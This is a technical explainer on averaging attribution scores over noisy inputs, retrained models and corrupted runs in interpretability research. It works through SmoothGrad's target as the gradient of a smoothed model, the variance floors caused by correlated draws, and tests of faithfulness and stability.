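# Averaging attributions over noisy inputs, retrained models and corrupted runs

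## What is being averaged, and what the average estimates

An attribution method explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring each of the things that may have contributed to it, such as the pixels or words of the input, the training examples, or the model's internal parts. These scores are often unstable. A change to a photograph too small for the eye to notice can rearrange them, and so can retraining the model. Researchers therefore often compute the scores many times under different random conditions and report the mean.

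SmoothGrad averages attributions over copies of an input with a little random noise added, TRAK over models trained on random subsets of the data, and causal tracing over runs in which noise has corrupted the input. The arithmetic is nearly the same in all three, but the meaning of the average depends on where the randomness came from and what purpose it served.

### Inputs, training examples and components

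Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) put the three kinds of attribution into one notation in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. A model f takes an input x and returns an output f(x), such as the score for the class "gazelle". All three kinds of attribution explain this same number. Feature attribution gives a score φᵢ(x) to each part of the input, data attribution gives a score ψⱼ(x) to each training example, and component attribution gives a score γₖ(x) to each internal part of the model, such as a neuron or a layer.

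A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, with its weights (the numbers set by training) held fixed. One form of feature attribution uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the input image. This gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that value changed by a tiny amount. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) starts from a picture of these derivatives, called a saliency map. In the paper's map for a photograph of a gazelle, the bright points match the animal only roughly.

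*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of data attribution, in which training examples score high if they helped the model towards its output and low if they pulled it away. The model judges whether a sentence answers a question. It was given a question about the musical genre of the group Lindisfarne and a sentence that does answer it. The highest-scoring training example was a question about the musical genre at a nightclub, labelled "yes". The lowest-scoring was a question about the genre in which Madonna began, labelled "no".

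The direct way to check such a score would be to remove the example and retrain, but the second training run would differ from the first for other reasons too. Training starts from random initial weights and goes through the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the training seed. Training on the same data with a different seed produces a somewhat different model.

Component attribution scores a model's internal components during a forward pass. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the language model should complete with "Seattle". They run the model once normally (the clean run), once with noise on the words that name the subject (the corrupted run), and once with the same noise but with a single internal state reset to its value from the clean run (the restored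 run). The state's score, called its indirect effect, is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus that in the corrupted run.

### What the randomness is for

Zhang and colleagues treat the three averages as one idea, the deliberate use of randomness and smoothing to make attributions more robust. This is a fair description of the procedures, but it doesn't distinguish what the noise does in each. One way to see the difference is to consider what would happen if the noise shrank to zero.

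SmoothGrad adds small amounts of noise to an input to sample points near it, then averages the gradients at those points. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivatives for a single pixel along a very short line through the space of images. The derivatives changed significantly, even though the images at the two ends look the same to a person and the model classified every image along the line correctly. The gradient at one point may therefore depend a good deal on where the point lies. The mean describes the region around the input, and it approaches the ordinary gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

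Training randomness is different because it comes with the way people train neural networks. Nobody introduced it in order to learn something, and no setting controls its size. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that image gradients vary considerably with it. Park and colleagues average over trained models because the training data cannot, by definition, explain a difference that comes from the seed alone. The seed is a nuisance for their purpose, but it need not be one for someone who wants to understand a single finished model.

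Causal tracing needs enough noise to make the model lose the fact, since otherwise there is no lost probability for the restored state to recover. Without noise, every indirect effect would be zero, however much the component matters. Meng and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words at its input. A mean over many draws of this noise is therefore an average over ways of breaking the input, and gives little information about how the model behaves on inputs close to the original.

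### Target, bias and variance

A draw is one random repetition, meaning one noisy input, one retrained model or one corrupted run. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the scores that n draws give to the same pixel, training example or component, and let Ā be their mean. As n grows, Ā approaches the target τ, which is the expected value of a single score under the distribution that produced the draws.

SmoothGrad estimates the expected gradient under Gaussian input noise of a chosen size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines the target for a component as its expected effect over a joint distribution of inputs and corruptions. For retraining, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) represents the output of a model trained on a subset S as F(S) + ε, where F(S) is the expected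 output over seeds and ε is seed noise with mean zero. Averaging over seeds estimates F(S).

Each of these definitions depends on choices, such as the size of the noise or of the training subsets. A different choice changes what the average estimates, rather than making the estimate noisier. Méloux and colleagues therefore measure variance separately from robustness. They define variance as how much a result changes when one resamples the data, and robustness as how much it changes when one varies the type of corruption or another setting of the method. Taking more draws helps only with variance.

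Let s² be the variance of a single draw. If the draws are independent, the variance of Ā is s²/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between Ā and the target:

standard error = s/√n

Four times as many draws halve it, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth.

Bias is the gap between the target and the quantity that somebody wanted to know, which may be called q. The mean of the draws has no bias with respect to its own target, so bias enters only when one says what q is. The expected squared error is then

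(τ − q)² + s²/n

for independent draws. The number of draws appears in the second term and nowhere in the first. *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, makes the same observation about averages of randomized decision trees. Such an average has the bias of a single tree, and any improvement has to come from lower variance.

### Draws that share something

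The rule s²/n fails when the draws are correlated. Suppose that every pair of draws has the same correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all n² covariances among its terms. Of these, n are the variances of single draws, each equal to s², and the other n(n − 1) are covariances between two draws, each equal to rs². Dividing by n² gives

Var(Ā) = s²/n + rs²(n − 1)/n = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) proves this identity for forests of decision trees and calls the part that remains after infinite averaging a covariance floor. The algebra doesn't depend on trees, so it also holds for attribution scores if the draws have equal variances and equal pairwise covariances. With s² = 1, the numbers are as follows.

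| Draws | Variance of the mean, r = 0 | Variance of the mean, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2008 |

At r = 0.2 no number of draws brings the variance below 0.2. A hundred such draws are worth fewer than five independent ones.

Whether r is zero depends on what is held fixed. *Random Forests* notes that two randomly grown trees have zero covariance given one training set, and that the correlation in the formula appears only when the training set varies too. The same is true of saliency maps. Suppose we average one trained model's gradients over 100 noisy copies of a photograph. If we are studying this particular model, the draws are independent and their mean approaches the model's own smoothed map. But if we are studying the models that this training procedure tends to produce, the draws are correlated, because all 100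 share a training seed.

We can write each score as τ + b + e, where b is a shift that belongs to the seed, e is the effect of the input noise, and the two are independent. If b has variance 0.2 and e has variance 0.8, the correlation between two draws from the same model is 0.2, and the floor is the variance of b. Because b is the same in all 100 draws, it does not affect their scatter. An error bar computed from that scatter would be √(0.8/100), or about 0.09. This is too small for the wider question, for which the true standard error is √0.208, or about 0.46.

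Redrawing the component that the draws share, here the trained model, reduces the variance that would otherwise remain. With k trained models and m noisy copies of the input for each, the variance becomes 0.2/k + 0.8/(km). Ten models with ten copies each give a variance of 0.028, compared with 0.208 for one model with a hundred copies. Both use the same number of gradients, but the first requires nine more training runs.

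The values 0.2 and 0.8 are only illustrative. The seed component can matter in practice: Woerl and colleagues report that qualitatively different attributions to image features remain possible with every method they tested, including SmoothGrad. A summary computed from the maps may be steadier than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that two types of correlation derived from attribution maps stayed highly stable when two image classifiers were retrained with other seeds, and that a third type was slightly less stable. The correlation between draws, r, therefore depends on the score and the question, and a model has no single value of r.

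### More draws and the right question

Averaging more draws brings an estimate closer to its target, but it doesn't show that the target answers the question being asked. An estimate can have a very small standard error and still be badly wrong for its intended purpose.

For example, a model with one input x and output |x| has a derivative of exactly 1 at x = 0.1. If we add Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the input, the derivative is 1 when the noisy input is positive, which has probability 0.54, and −1 when it is negative. The target, the expected derivative under this noise, is therefore about 0.08. Averaging 100 draws estimates it with a standard error of about 0.1, and averaging 10,000 draws reduces the standard error to 0.01.

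The estimate of 0.08 is correct for the average slope across the neighbourhood, but it is wrong by 0.92 for the local slope at x = 0.1, which describes the effect of a tiny increase in x. Taking ten thousand draws only makes that wrong answer more precise. The draws can't determine which of these slopes someone should use. The order of operations also affects the target. If one takes the absolute value of each derivative before averaging, every draw equals 1 and so does the target.

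Real saliency maps raise the same difficulty, and there is no known answer to compare them against. Smilkov and colleagues concede that one cannot tell in advance whether the speckle in a raw map reflects how the network classifies or something more superficial. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which applies the same smoothing to a different kind of map, still calls this uncertain. Smoothing suppresses the speckle either way, so if the network does rely on scattered pixels, the smoothed map is less accurate than the raw one.

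More draws also cannot reconcile two methods that estimate different quantities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, and that its scores have meaning only relative to choices such as the reference input or the distribution of perturbations. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be sampling error, which averaging would reduce, but averaging would not remove any disagreement that comes from the methods' definitions.

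Tests of attributions can also converge on the wrong value. To test a data attribution, researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and correlate the models' outputs with those the attribution predicts. Each model's output contains seed noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Vary and colleagues show that, with a fixed number of seeds per subset, the estimate converges on this weakened correlation as the number of subsets grows. Correcting it requires training with more seeds on each subset, or using at least two to estimate the variance of the seed noise and subtract its contribution.

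## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input

A raw saliency map needs one gradient computation. SmoothGrad repeats the computation on noisy copies of the input and averages the results, leaving the network itself unchanged. For an image x and a class c, Smilkov and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of draws n.
2. Add an independent Gaussian random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
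3. Compute the gradient of the score for class c at this noisy image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new noise until there are n gradients, and average them pixel by pixel.

If M(x) is the gradient of the class score at x, the result is

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value receives its own noise of the same size. The class c stays the same throughout, even if the network would classify some of the noisy copies differently.

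### The conjecture and the first evidence

Smilkov and colleagues justify the averaging by conjecturing that raw maps look speckled because the derivatives of the class score fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The class score of such a network is piecewise linear, and its derivatives jump where two pieces meet. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect the derivatives to vary smoothly. The derivative at any one point may therefore contain large, meaningless local variation, which an average over the neighbourhood would cancel.

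Their direct evidence for the fluctuation is how one pixel's derivatives change along one short line. The far end of the line was set by a single draw of noise with standard deviation 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is at most a tenth of the noise they recommend. The example shows that derivatives can change quickly, but not that the changes are meaningless. Averaging over noise of the recommended size also removes variation on much longer scales, which they did not examine in this example.

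The main experiments used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and a small network for handwritten digits. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct maps to compare them with. They looked for maps that were coherent, highlighting the object and leaving the background dark, and discriminative, changing with the class. In a photograph of a monkey with a spoon, for example, a discriminative map for "monkey" highlights the monkey rather than the spoon.

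"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that, in a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from the raw gradient or from Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a reference image to the actual one. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. In the paper's examples with two recognizable objects, SmoothGrad also looked best at distinguishing the two objects.

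They settled on noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 draws. Training the network on noisy images also made its maps cleaner, and combining this with averaging over noisy copies gave the most coherent maps.

Smilkov and colleagues leave open whether the raw speckle accurately represents the network. They add that the sharpening could instead occur because random noise affects some textures more than others.

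### The slope of a smoothed model

The quantity that SmoothGrad estimates has an exact description, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. Let f(x) be the class score, and define a smoothed model

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

whose output at x is the original model's mean output over noisy copies of x. Increase pixel i by a small amount h, writing eᵢ for a change of one unit in that pixel alone. The smoothed model's output then changes at the rate

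[f_σ(x + heᵢ) − f_σ(x)]/h = E{[f(x + ε + heᵢ) − f(x + ε)]/h}

As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the derivative of f_σ. The ratio inside the expectation becomes the derivative of f at the noisy input. Hence

∂f_σ/∂xᵢ (x) = E[∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right side. As Sarpong and Commey write in their survey, the signed average is an exact gradient of a smoothed model. With enough draws, a SmoothGrad map therefore gives the correct slopes of f_σ, which is a different function from the trained and deployed model.

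The derivation requires moving the limit inside the expectation. This is valid for a ReLU network because the output is continuous, the slopes are bounded, and the noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a join between two pieces. It isn't valid for a function with a jump, such as one that steps from 0 to 1. The derivative of that function is zero everywhere except at the step, so every sampled gradient would be zero, even though the smoothed function has a slope.

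Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, write the same target as a convolution, meaning a weighted average of the gradients around x with weights from the Gaussian density. A less obvious description comes from Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. They compare SmoothGrad with a variant of LIME, a method that perturbs an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Their variant draws Gaussian perturbations and fits a linear function by least squares. They prove that its target is identical to SmoothGrad's, and that the score of feature i is

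cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ²

where a is a noisy input. There is no gradient in this formula. It measures how closely the output follows the feature across the whole cloud of noisy inputs, and one could estimate it from the model's outputs alone.

### A ripple that averaging removes

A function of one variable allows a direct comparison between these slopes and the real changes in output. Take

f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x)

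which is a steady rise with a small ripple on it. The ripple never moves f by more than 0.05, but it repeats every 0.063 units of x, so it is steep. The derivative is 1 + 5 cos(100x), and at x = 0 it equals 6.

With added noise ε of standard deviation 0.03, the expected value of cos(100ε) is exp(−(100 × 0.03)²/2) = exp(−4.5), or 0.011. The smoothed slope is therefore 1 + 5 × 0.011, about 1.06, with nearly all of the ripple removed. The slope at a single draw ranges from −4 to 6, with a standard deviation of 3.54. Averaging 50 draws leaves a standard error of 3.54/√50 = 0.5, almost half the smoothed slope. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 1,250 draws.

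| Step from x = 0 | Actual change in f | Raw slope × step | Smoothed slope × step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.052 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.6 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 3 | 0.528 |

For a step of 0.01, the smoothed slope predicts about a fifth of the actual change, because averaging removed the ripple, which was a real feature of the function. For a step of 0.5, the smoothed slope is only 8% too high, whereas the raw slope is too high by a factor of six. The raw slope is the correct derivative of f, and the smoothed slope is the correct derivative of f_σ. Which is more useful depends on the size of the change being predicted. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand how fine the ripples are, and their width may vary between pixels.

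### Absolute values, squares and variances

People who use SmoothGrad average either the signed derivatives or their absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues average the signed derivatives in their formula, and discuss absolute values only as a way to turn a map into colours. Sarpong and Commey's survey averages the absolute values. They point out that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model, because the mean of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of the mean. Derivatives of opposite sign cancel in the signed average but not in the average of absolute values.

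One can also take the mean of the squared derivatives, or the variance of the derivatives across the draws, which is called VarGrad. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the mean of the squared derivatives equals VarGrad plus the square of the SmoothGrad score. The table gives these scores at x = 0 with noise of 0.03, for the function above and for its ripple alone.

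| Score at x = 0 | x + 0.05 sin(100x) | 0.05 sin(100x) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw derivative | 6 | 5 |
| Mean of signed derivatives | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Mean of absolute derivatives | 3.26 | 3.18 |
| Mean of squared derivatives | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| Variance of derivatives | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Only the signed mean clearly separates a function that rises from one that only ripples. The ripple dominates the absolute and squared versions, and the rise doesn't affect the variance. A pixel may therefore be bright in a map of absolute or squared values because the output is locally very sensitive to it, even though the direction of the effect reverses from one noisy copy to the next. This sensitivity may be worth knowing about, but it differs from a consistent effect on the score.

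Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, analysed SmoothGrad and VarGrad by expanding the gradient in a Taylor series around x. For a function of one variable their result for SmoothGrad is

E[f′(x + ε)] ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

The terms with odd powers of the noise vanish because positive and negative noise are equally likely. For VarGrad, the series begins with σ²f″(x)² and contains no first derivative. Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth and that VarGrad is independent of the gradient.

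The second conclusion holds because adding a linear term to f shifts every derivative by the same constant, which doesn't change the variance. This is why the last row of the table has the same value twice. It also counts against the claim in Sarpong and Commey's survey that VarGrad, like SmoothGrad, estimates the gradient of a smoothed model.

The first conclusion is harder to accept, because the series in which Seo and colleagues found no separate smoothing term is itself an expansion of the Gaussian average. In the sine example, its terms are 6, −22.5, 50.6, −75.9 and so on. They grow in size before they shrink, so the first few give no idea of the total, which is the smoothed slope of 1.06.

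ReLU networks are a further problem for the expansion because they are exactly linear around almost every point. All their higher derivatives are zero there, so the series reduces to the raw gradient, whatever the noise level. Seo and colleagues note that most modern networks are only piecewise smooth, and cite theoretical results that a neural network can approximate any smooth function. But two functions can have nearly equal outputs and very different derivatives, as with the ripple. Seo and colleagues also conjecture that higher derivatives are related to good explanations, and acknowledge that computing the series for a real network is infeasible.

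### Noise level and number of draws

The noise level deserves the most attention because it determines what quantity the average estimates. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best level varies from image to image, even for a single network.

More noise makes the SmoothGrad target more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance r changes the target by at most Gr/(2σ). In the sine example, moving from x = 0 to x = 0.031 changes the raw slope from 6 to −4, but the smoothed slope only from 1.06 to 0.94. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) shows with proofs and experiments that wider noise also makes the map less sensitive to randomness in training, though the map then departs further from the raw gradient. This stability comes partly from discarding local detail, so it can't show that the detail was unimportant.

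A second problem is that noise pushes some pixel values outside the range of any real image. Zhou and colleagues added 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, drawing 50 noisy copies of each. On average, 12.62% of the pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph was affected. Drawing more copies can't correct this, because the average being estimated is defined over a distribution that includes the invalid inputs.

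Their remedy, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level in proportion to the distance between its value and the nearer end of the range. At the recommended setting, the standard deviation is that distance divided by about 2.24. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) likewise sets the noise width so that noisy values stay in range with a chosen probability, and also tries distributions other than the Gaussian. The derivation of the smoothed slope above still holds for those distributions because it doesn't depend on the shape of the noise.

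AdaptGrad's maps look cleaner and score higher on most of the measures of sparseness and information content that Zhou and colleagues report, though they acknowledge that such measures assess an explanation only indirectly. Part of the difference may also come from using less noise. If pixel values are spread evenly over their range, AdaptGrad's noise averages about 11% of that range, against 20% for the SmoothGrad maps it is compared with. A pure black or pure white pixel receives no noise, so the neighbourhood being averaged depends on the brightness of the image.

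Several groups have arrived at similar numbers of draws by looking at maps. Zhou and colleagues saw the map of a dog stop changing visibly at about 50 to 70 draws, close to Smilkov and colleagues' figure of 50. But a map's error can still be large at that point. Going from 50 to 100 draws reduces the standard error by only 29%, which would be hard to see in a picture. In the sine example, the error would still be 0.35.

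Agarwal and colleagues give a sufficient number of draws. To bring the whole map within a distance e of its target with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ C(G/e)² ln(d/δ)

where d is the number of input features and C is a constant that they don't specify. Halving the permitted error quadruples n. The number of features matters much less. With δ = 0.05 and the same G, going from 15 features to the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image multiplies the bound by only 2.6. The largest gradient matters a great deal, and *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a convergence result for SmoothGrad with the same dependence.

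Their experiments needed far fewer draws than the bound suggests. SmoothGrad and the LIME variant agreed closely from about 100 draws onward, and SmoothGrad's response to small changes in the input levelled off at about 200. Convergence was faster with less noise and slower for a less accurate model. Their networks had two layers of ten smooth units and at most 15 input features, so these draw counts may not hold for a large ReLU classifier.

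Measuring the error is safer than using a standard number of draws. The spread of a pixel's derivatives across the draws gives the standard error of its score. Computing it requires no extra gradients, only a running total of the squared derivatives.

*Applicability Evaluation of Selected xAI Methods for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) for extracting the parameters of a signal. It describes n as the size of the window over which the gradients are averaged, which confuses n with σ. The width of the neighbourhood depends on σ, and increasing n samples the same neighbourhood more densely.

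### From an average to a picture

The averaged gradient can be displayed with its signs or as absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found positive values informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign of the gradient in these images depends on context, since brightening a pixel might raise the score for a white ball on a dark background and lower it for a dark ball on a bright one.

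Taking the absolute value after averaging preserves the link to the smoothed model but makes sampling error harder to recognize. Suppose a pixel's smoothed slope is zero and its estimate has Gaussian error with a standard error of 0.5. The absolute value of the estimate will then average about 0.4. Errors that would scatter evenly around zero in a signed map instead brighten the whole image slightly, and only more draws will reduce this effect.

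A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale extends to the largest value, the map may be almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a 224 × 224 map, this gives about 500 pixels the same maximum brightness, and the picture no longer shows how they rank. Any later calculation should use the uncapped values.

Clipping the noisy image, which moves out-of-range pixels back to the nearest valid value, changes what the average estimates. A white pixel can then only become darker, so its noise no longer has mean zero. The average of the gradients at the clipped images is also no longer the gradient of the average output, because when a pixel is clipped, a small change to its value before clipping doesn't affect the clipped image.

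### Smoothing other attribution methods

Any gradient-based map can replace the raw gradient in step 3. Smilkov and colleagues applied the procedure to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation and found that both produced more coherent maps. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* mentions averaging layer-wise relevance propagation maps in the same way. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output among its inputs by working backwards one layer at a time.

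The properties of the averaged scores depend on the base method. Integrated Gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the input x and the reference x′. Averaging them over noisy copies of x with the reference fixed gives scores that add up to f_σ(x) − f(x′), where f_σ(x) is the smoothed model's output, the mean of f over the noisy copies. The gap between f_σ(x) and f(x) is easy to compute and worth reporting.

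Some base methods multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. This makes sense in a linear model, where the product is the feature's contribution to the score. But Smilkov and colleagues warn that if black is coded as 0, the resulting map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however important the ball is. The sharp edges in such a map may also come from the photograph rather than the gradients.

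Papers can use the name SmoothGrad for different calculations. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which scores the words read by language models, lists SmoothGrad alongside Integrated Gradients as a complementary technique. The implementation it uses, from the software library Captum, averages Integrated Gradients over noisy inputs. Both sets of scores therefore depend on Integrated Gradients, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

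### Noise for tokens

In a language model, researchers add the noise to the embeddings of the input tokens, which are the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. They can't add it to the tokens themselves, because those are words or pieces of words and can't be changed by a small amount. *GrAInS* (2025) uses gradients to find influential tokens in language models and in models that also accept images, in order to steer the models' outputs. It compared SmoothGrad with other gradient methods and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable on both kinds of model.

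The advice to use noise of 10% to 20% of the input range doesn't transfer well to embeddings, which have no fixed limits equivalent to black and white. Noise also accumulates over dimensions, so noise of size σ in each coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional embedding moves the vector by about 64σ in total. This total is therefore the quantity to compare with the embedding's length and the distances between tokens. Unlike a noisy photograph, which is still recognizable as a photograph, a displaced embedding may not correspond to any token the model received in training.

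*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) considers several kinds of noise for disrupting malicious prompts while keeping the meaning of ordinary ones. It warns that large noise of equal size in all directions may disturb the direction of the embedding, which may carry essential meaning. As an alternative, it tests noise at right angles to the embedding. In high dimensions the two kinds of noise are almost the same. With 4,096 coordinates, restricting the noise to right angles removes on average only 1/4,096 of its variance. Right-angle noise also changes the embedding's direction, since moving a vector sideways rotates it. For attribution, the size of the noise is likely to matter more than the choice between these two kinds.

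The gradient for each token is a vector with thousands of entries, but a saliency map needs a single number per token. If the vectors are averaged over the draws before the length is taken, the result is still tied to the smoothed model, because the averaged vector estimates that model's gradient. Taking the length in every draw and then averaging the lengths has the same effect as averaging absolute values.

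### Smoothed maps of training influence

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses SmoothGrad to find which regions of a training image influenced a prediction on a test image. It computes the gradient of the loss on each image with respect to the network's weights. The influence score is the cosine similarity of these two gradients. A high score means that a training step on the training image should also reduce the loss on the test image. The map of influential regions is the derivative of this score with respect to the training image's pixels, averaged over about 50 copies of that image with noise of 5% to 20%.

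In one demonstration, a network learned to tell sheep from cows using training photographs in which a red square accompanied the sheep. It then misclassified sheep without the square. Grad-CAM, an ordinary saliency method, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test photograph. It could not have highlighted the square because that photograph didn't contain one. The smoothed influence map of the most influential training photograph highlighted the square.

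The smoothed-model identity does not fully apply to these maps because the network, a ResNet-18, uses ReLU units. When a small change to the training image switches one of these units on or off, the gradient with respect to the weights can jump, and the influence score jumps with it. As with the step function, averaging the derivatives misses these jumps, so the smoothed map is a well-defined average but not exactly the slope of the average influence score.

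The same work also tests the influence maps numerically on small CIFAR-10 images. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the training image, replaced the others with the dataset's mean, took one training step on the result and measured the loss on the test image. They then did the same with randomly chosen pixels. With 20% of the pixels kept, the change in loss was lower by 0.16 for the high-scoring pixels (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.21). The advantage was statistically clear with 10% to 60% of the pixels kept, but not with 70%. The test supports the influence maps but doesn't measure what the smoothing added, because it didn't include the unsmoothed map.

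## Testing whether a smoothed saliency map is more faithful or only cleaner

A smoothed map looks cleaner whether or not it describes the model more accurately, so researchers have devised numerical tests. Some measure faithfulness, which is how well the attribution scores match what changes the model's output. Others measure stability, which is how little the scores change when the input does.

Most of the scores below date from 2017 to 2019 and come from small networks or from convolutional image classifiers, which scan small filters across a picture. The procedures also apply to newer models, but the scores may not hold for transformers.

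### Predicting how the output changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the map to predict what happens when the input changes. They subtract a random change I from the input x, multiply each pixel's change by its score in the map φ(x), and add up the products. The sum is the predicted fall in the output. Its mean squared error is the map's infidelity:

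infidelity = E[(I·φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

The result depends on which changes to the input the test uses. For plain gradients on MNIST handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues replaced the digit with a noisy blank image. For maps that multiply the gradient by the input, they blanked out random squares.

They also define a map's sensitivity as the largest distance between φ(x) and φ(y) over all inputs y within a small radius of x. A method that returns the same scores for every input has a sensitivity of zero, so low sensitivity alone is no reason to trust a map. The table gives their averages over 50 images for the gradient with and without smoothing.

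| Images and map | Sensitivity, raw | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, raw | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves both infidelity and sensitivity for every method and dataset. The gains on MNIST were large, but on CIFAR-10 the gradient's sensitivity did not change, and on ImageNet its infidelity fell by only 0.01. They rescaled each map to fit the output changes as well as possible, so the infidelity figures reflect the pattern of the scores but not their overall size. They estimated sensitivity from 50 random nearby points, which may not include the one where the map changes most.

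As in the sine example, averaging can improve predictions of large changes. For example, one function of two variables, a and b, responds to only one of them at a time where a is larger than b, and the variable it responds to switches whenever a − b passes a whole number. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large neighbourhood gives each variable a slope of about 0.5, which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

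This advantage has an exact form. Finding the scores with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares regression of the output's change on the input's change, with the solution

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I(f(x) − f(x − I))]

Suppose that I is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every pixel. Then E[IIᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix and E[I f(x)] is zero, which leaves

φ* = −E[I f(x − I)]/σ²

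This is the same covariance score that Agarwal and colleagues derived for SmoothGrad, so with enough draws, no other set of scores predicts the effect of Gaussian changes of size σ better than SmoothGrad.

The result doesn't extend to other kinds of change. When Yeh and colleagues fitted scores to the removal of squares from ImageNet photographs, the infidelity was 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the smoothed gradient. The fitted scores gave the most faithful map in this comparison but also the least stable, with a sensitivity of 1.33, higher than the raw gradient's.

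As Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. A practitioner who tunes the noise only for stability will therefore keep increasing it. They can instead choose the noise level that minimizes infidelity, provided that the input changes used to measure it resemble the ones of interest.

Lower infidelity did not make the smoothed gradient more useful to people in a small experiment by the same group. Sixteen people used maps to judge whether each of two classifiers relied on a picture of a bird or frog or on the caption beside it, giving 32 judgements per method. Smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, a difference of one answer and no better than guessing. People who saw the scores with the lowest infidelity were right 88% of the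 time. Those scores had an advantage, because Yeh and colleagues had fitted them to the removal of the left or right half of the image, which is the distinction people were asked to make.

### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

Removal tests delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. But pictures with deleted pixels are unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. When Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deleted a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%.

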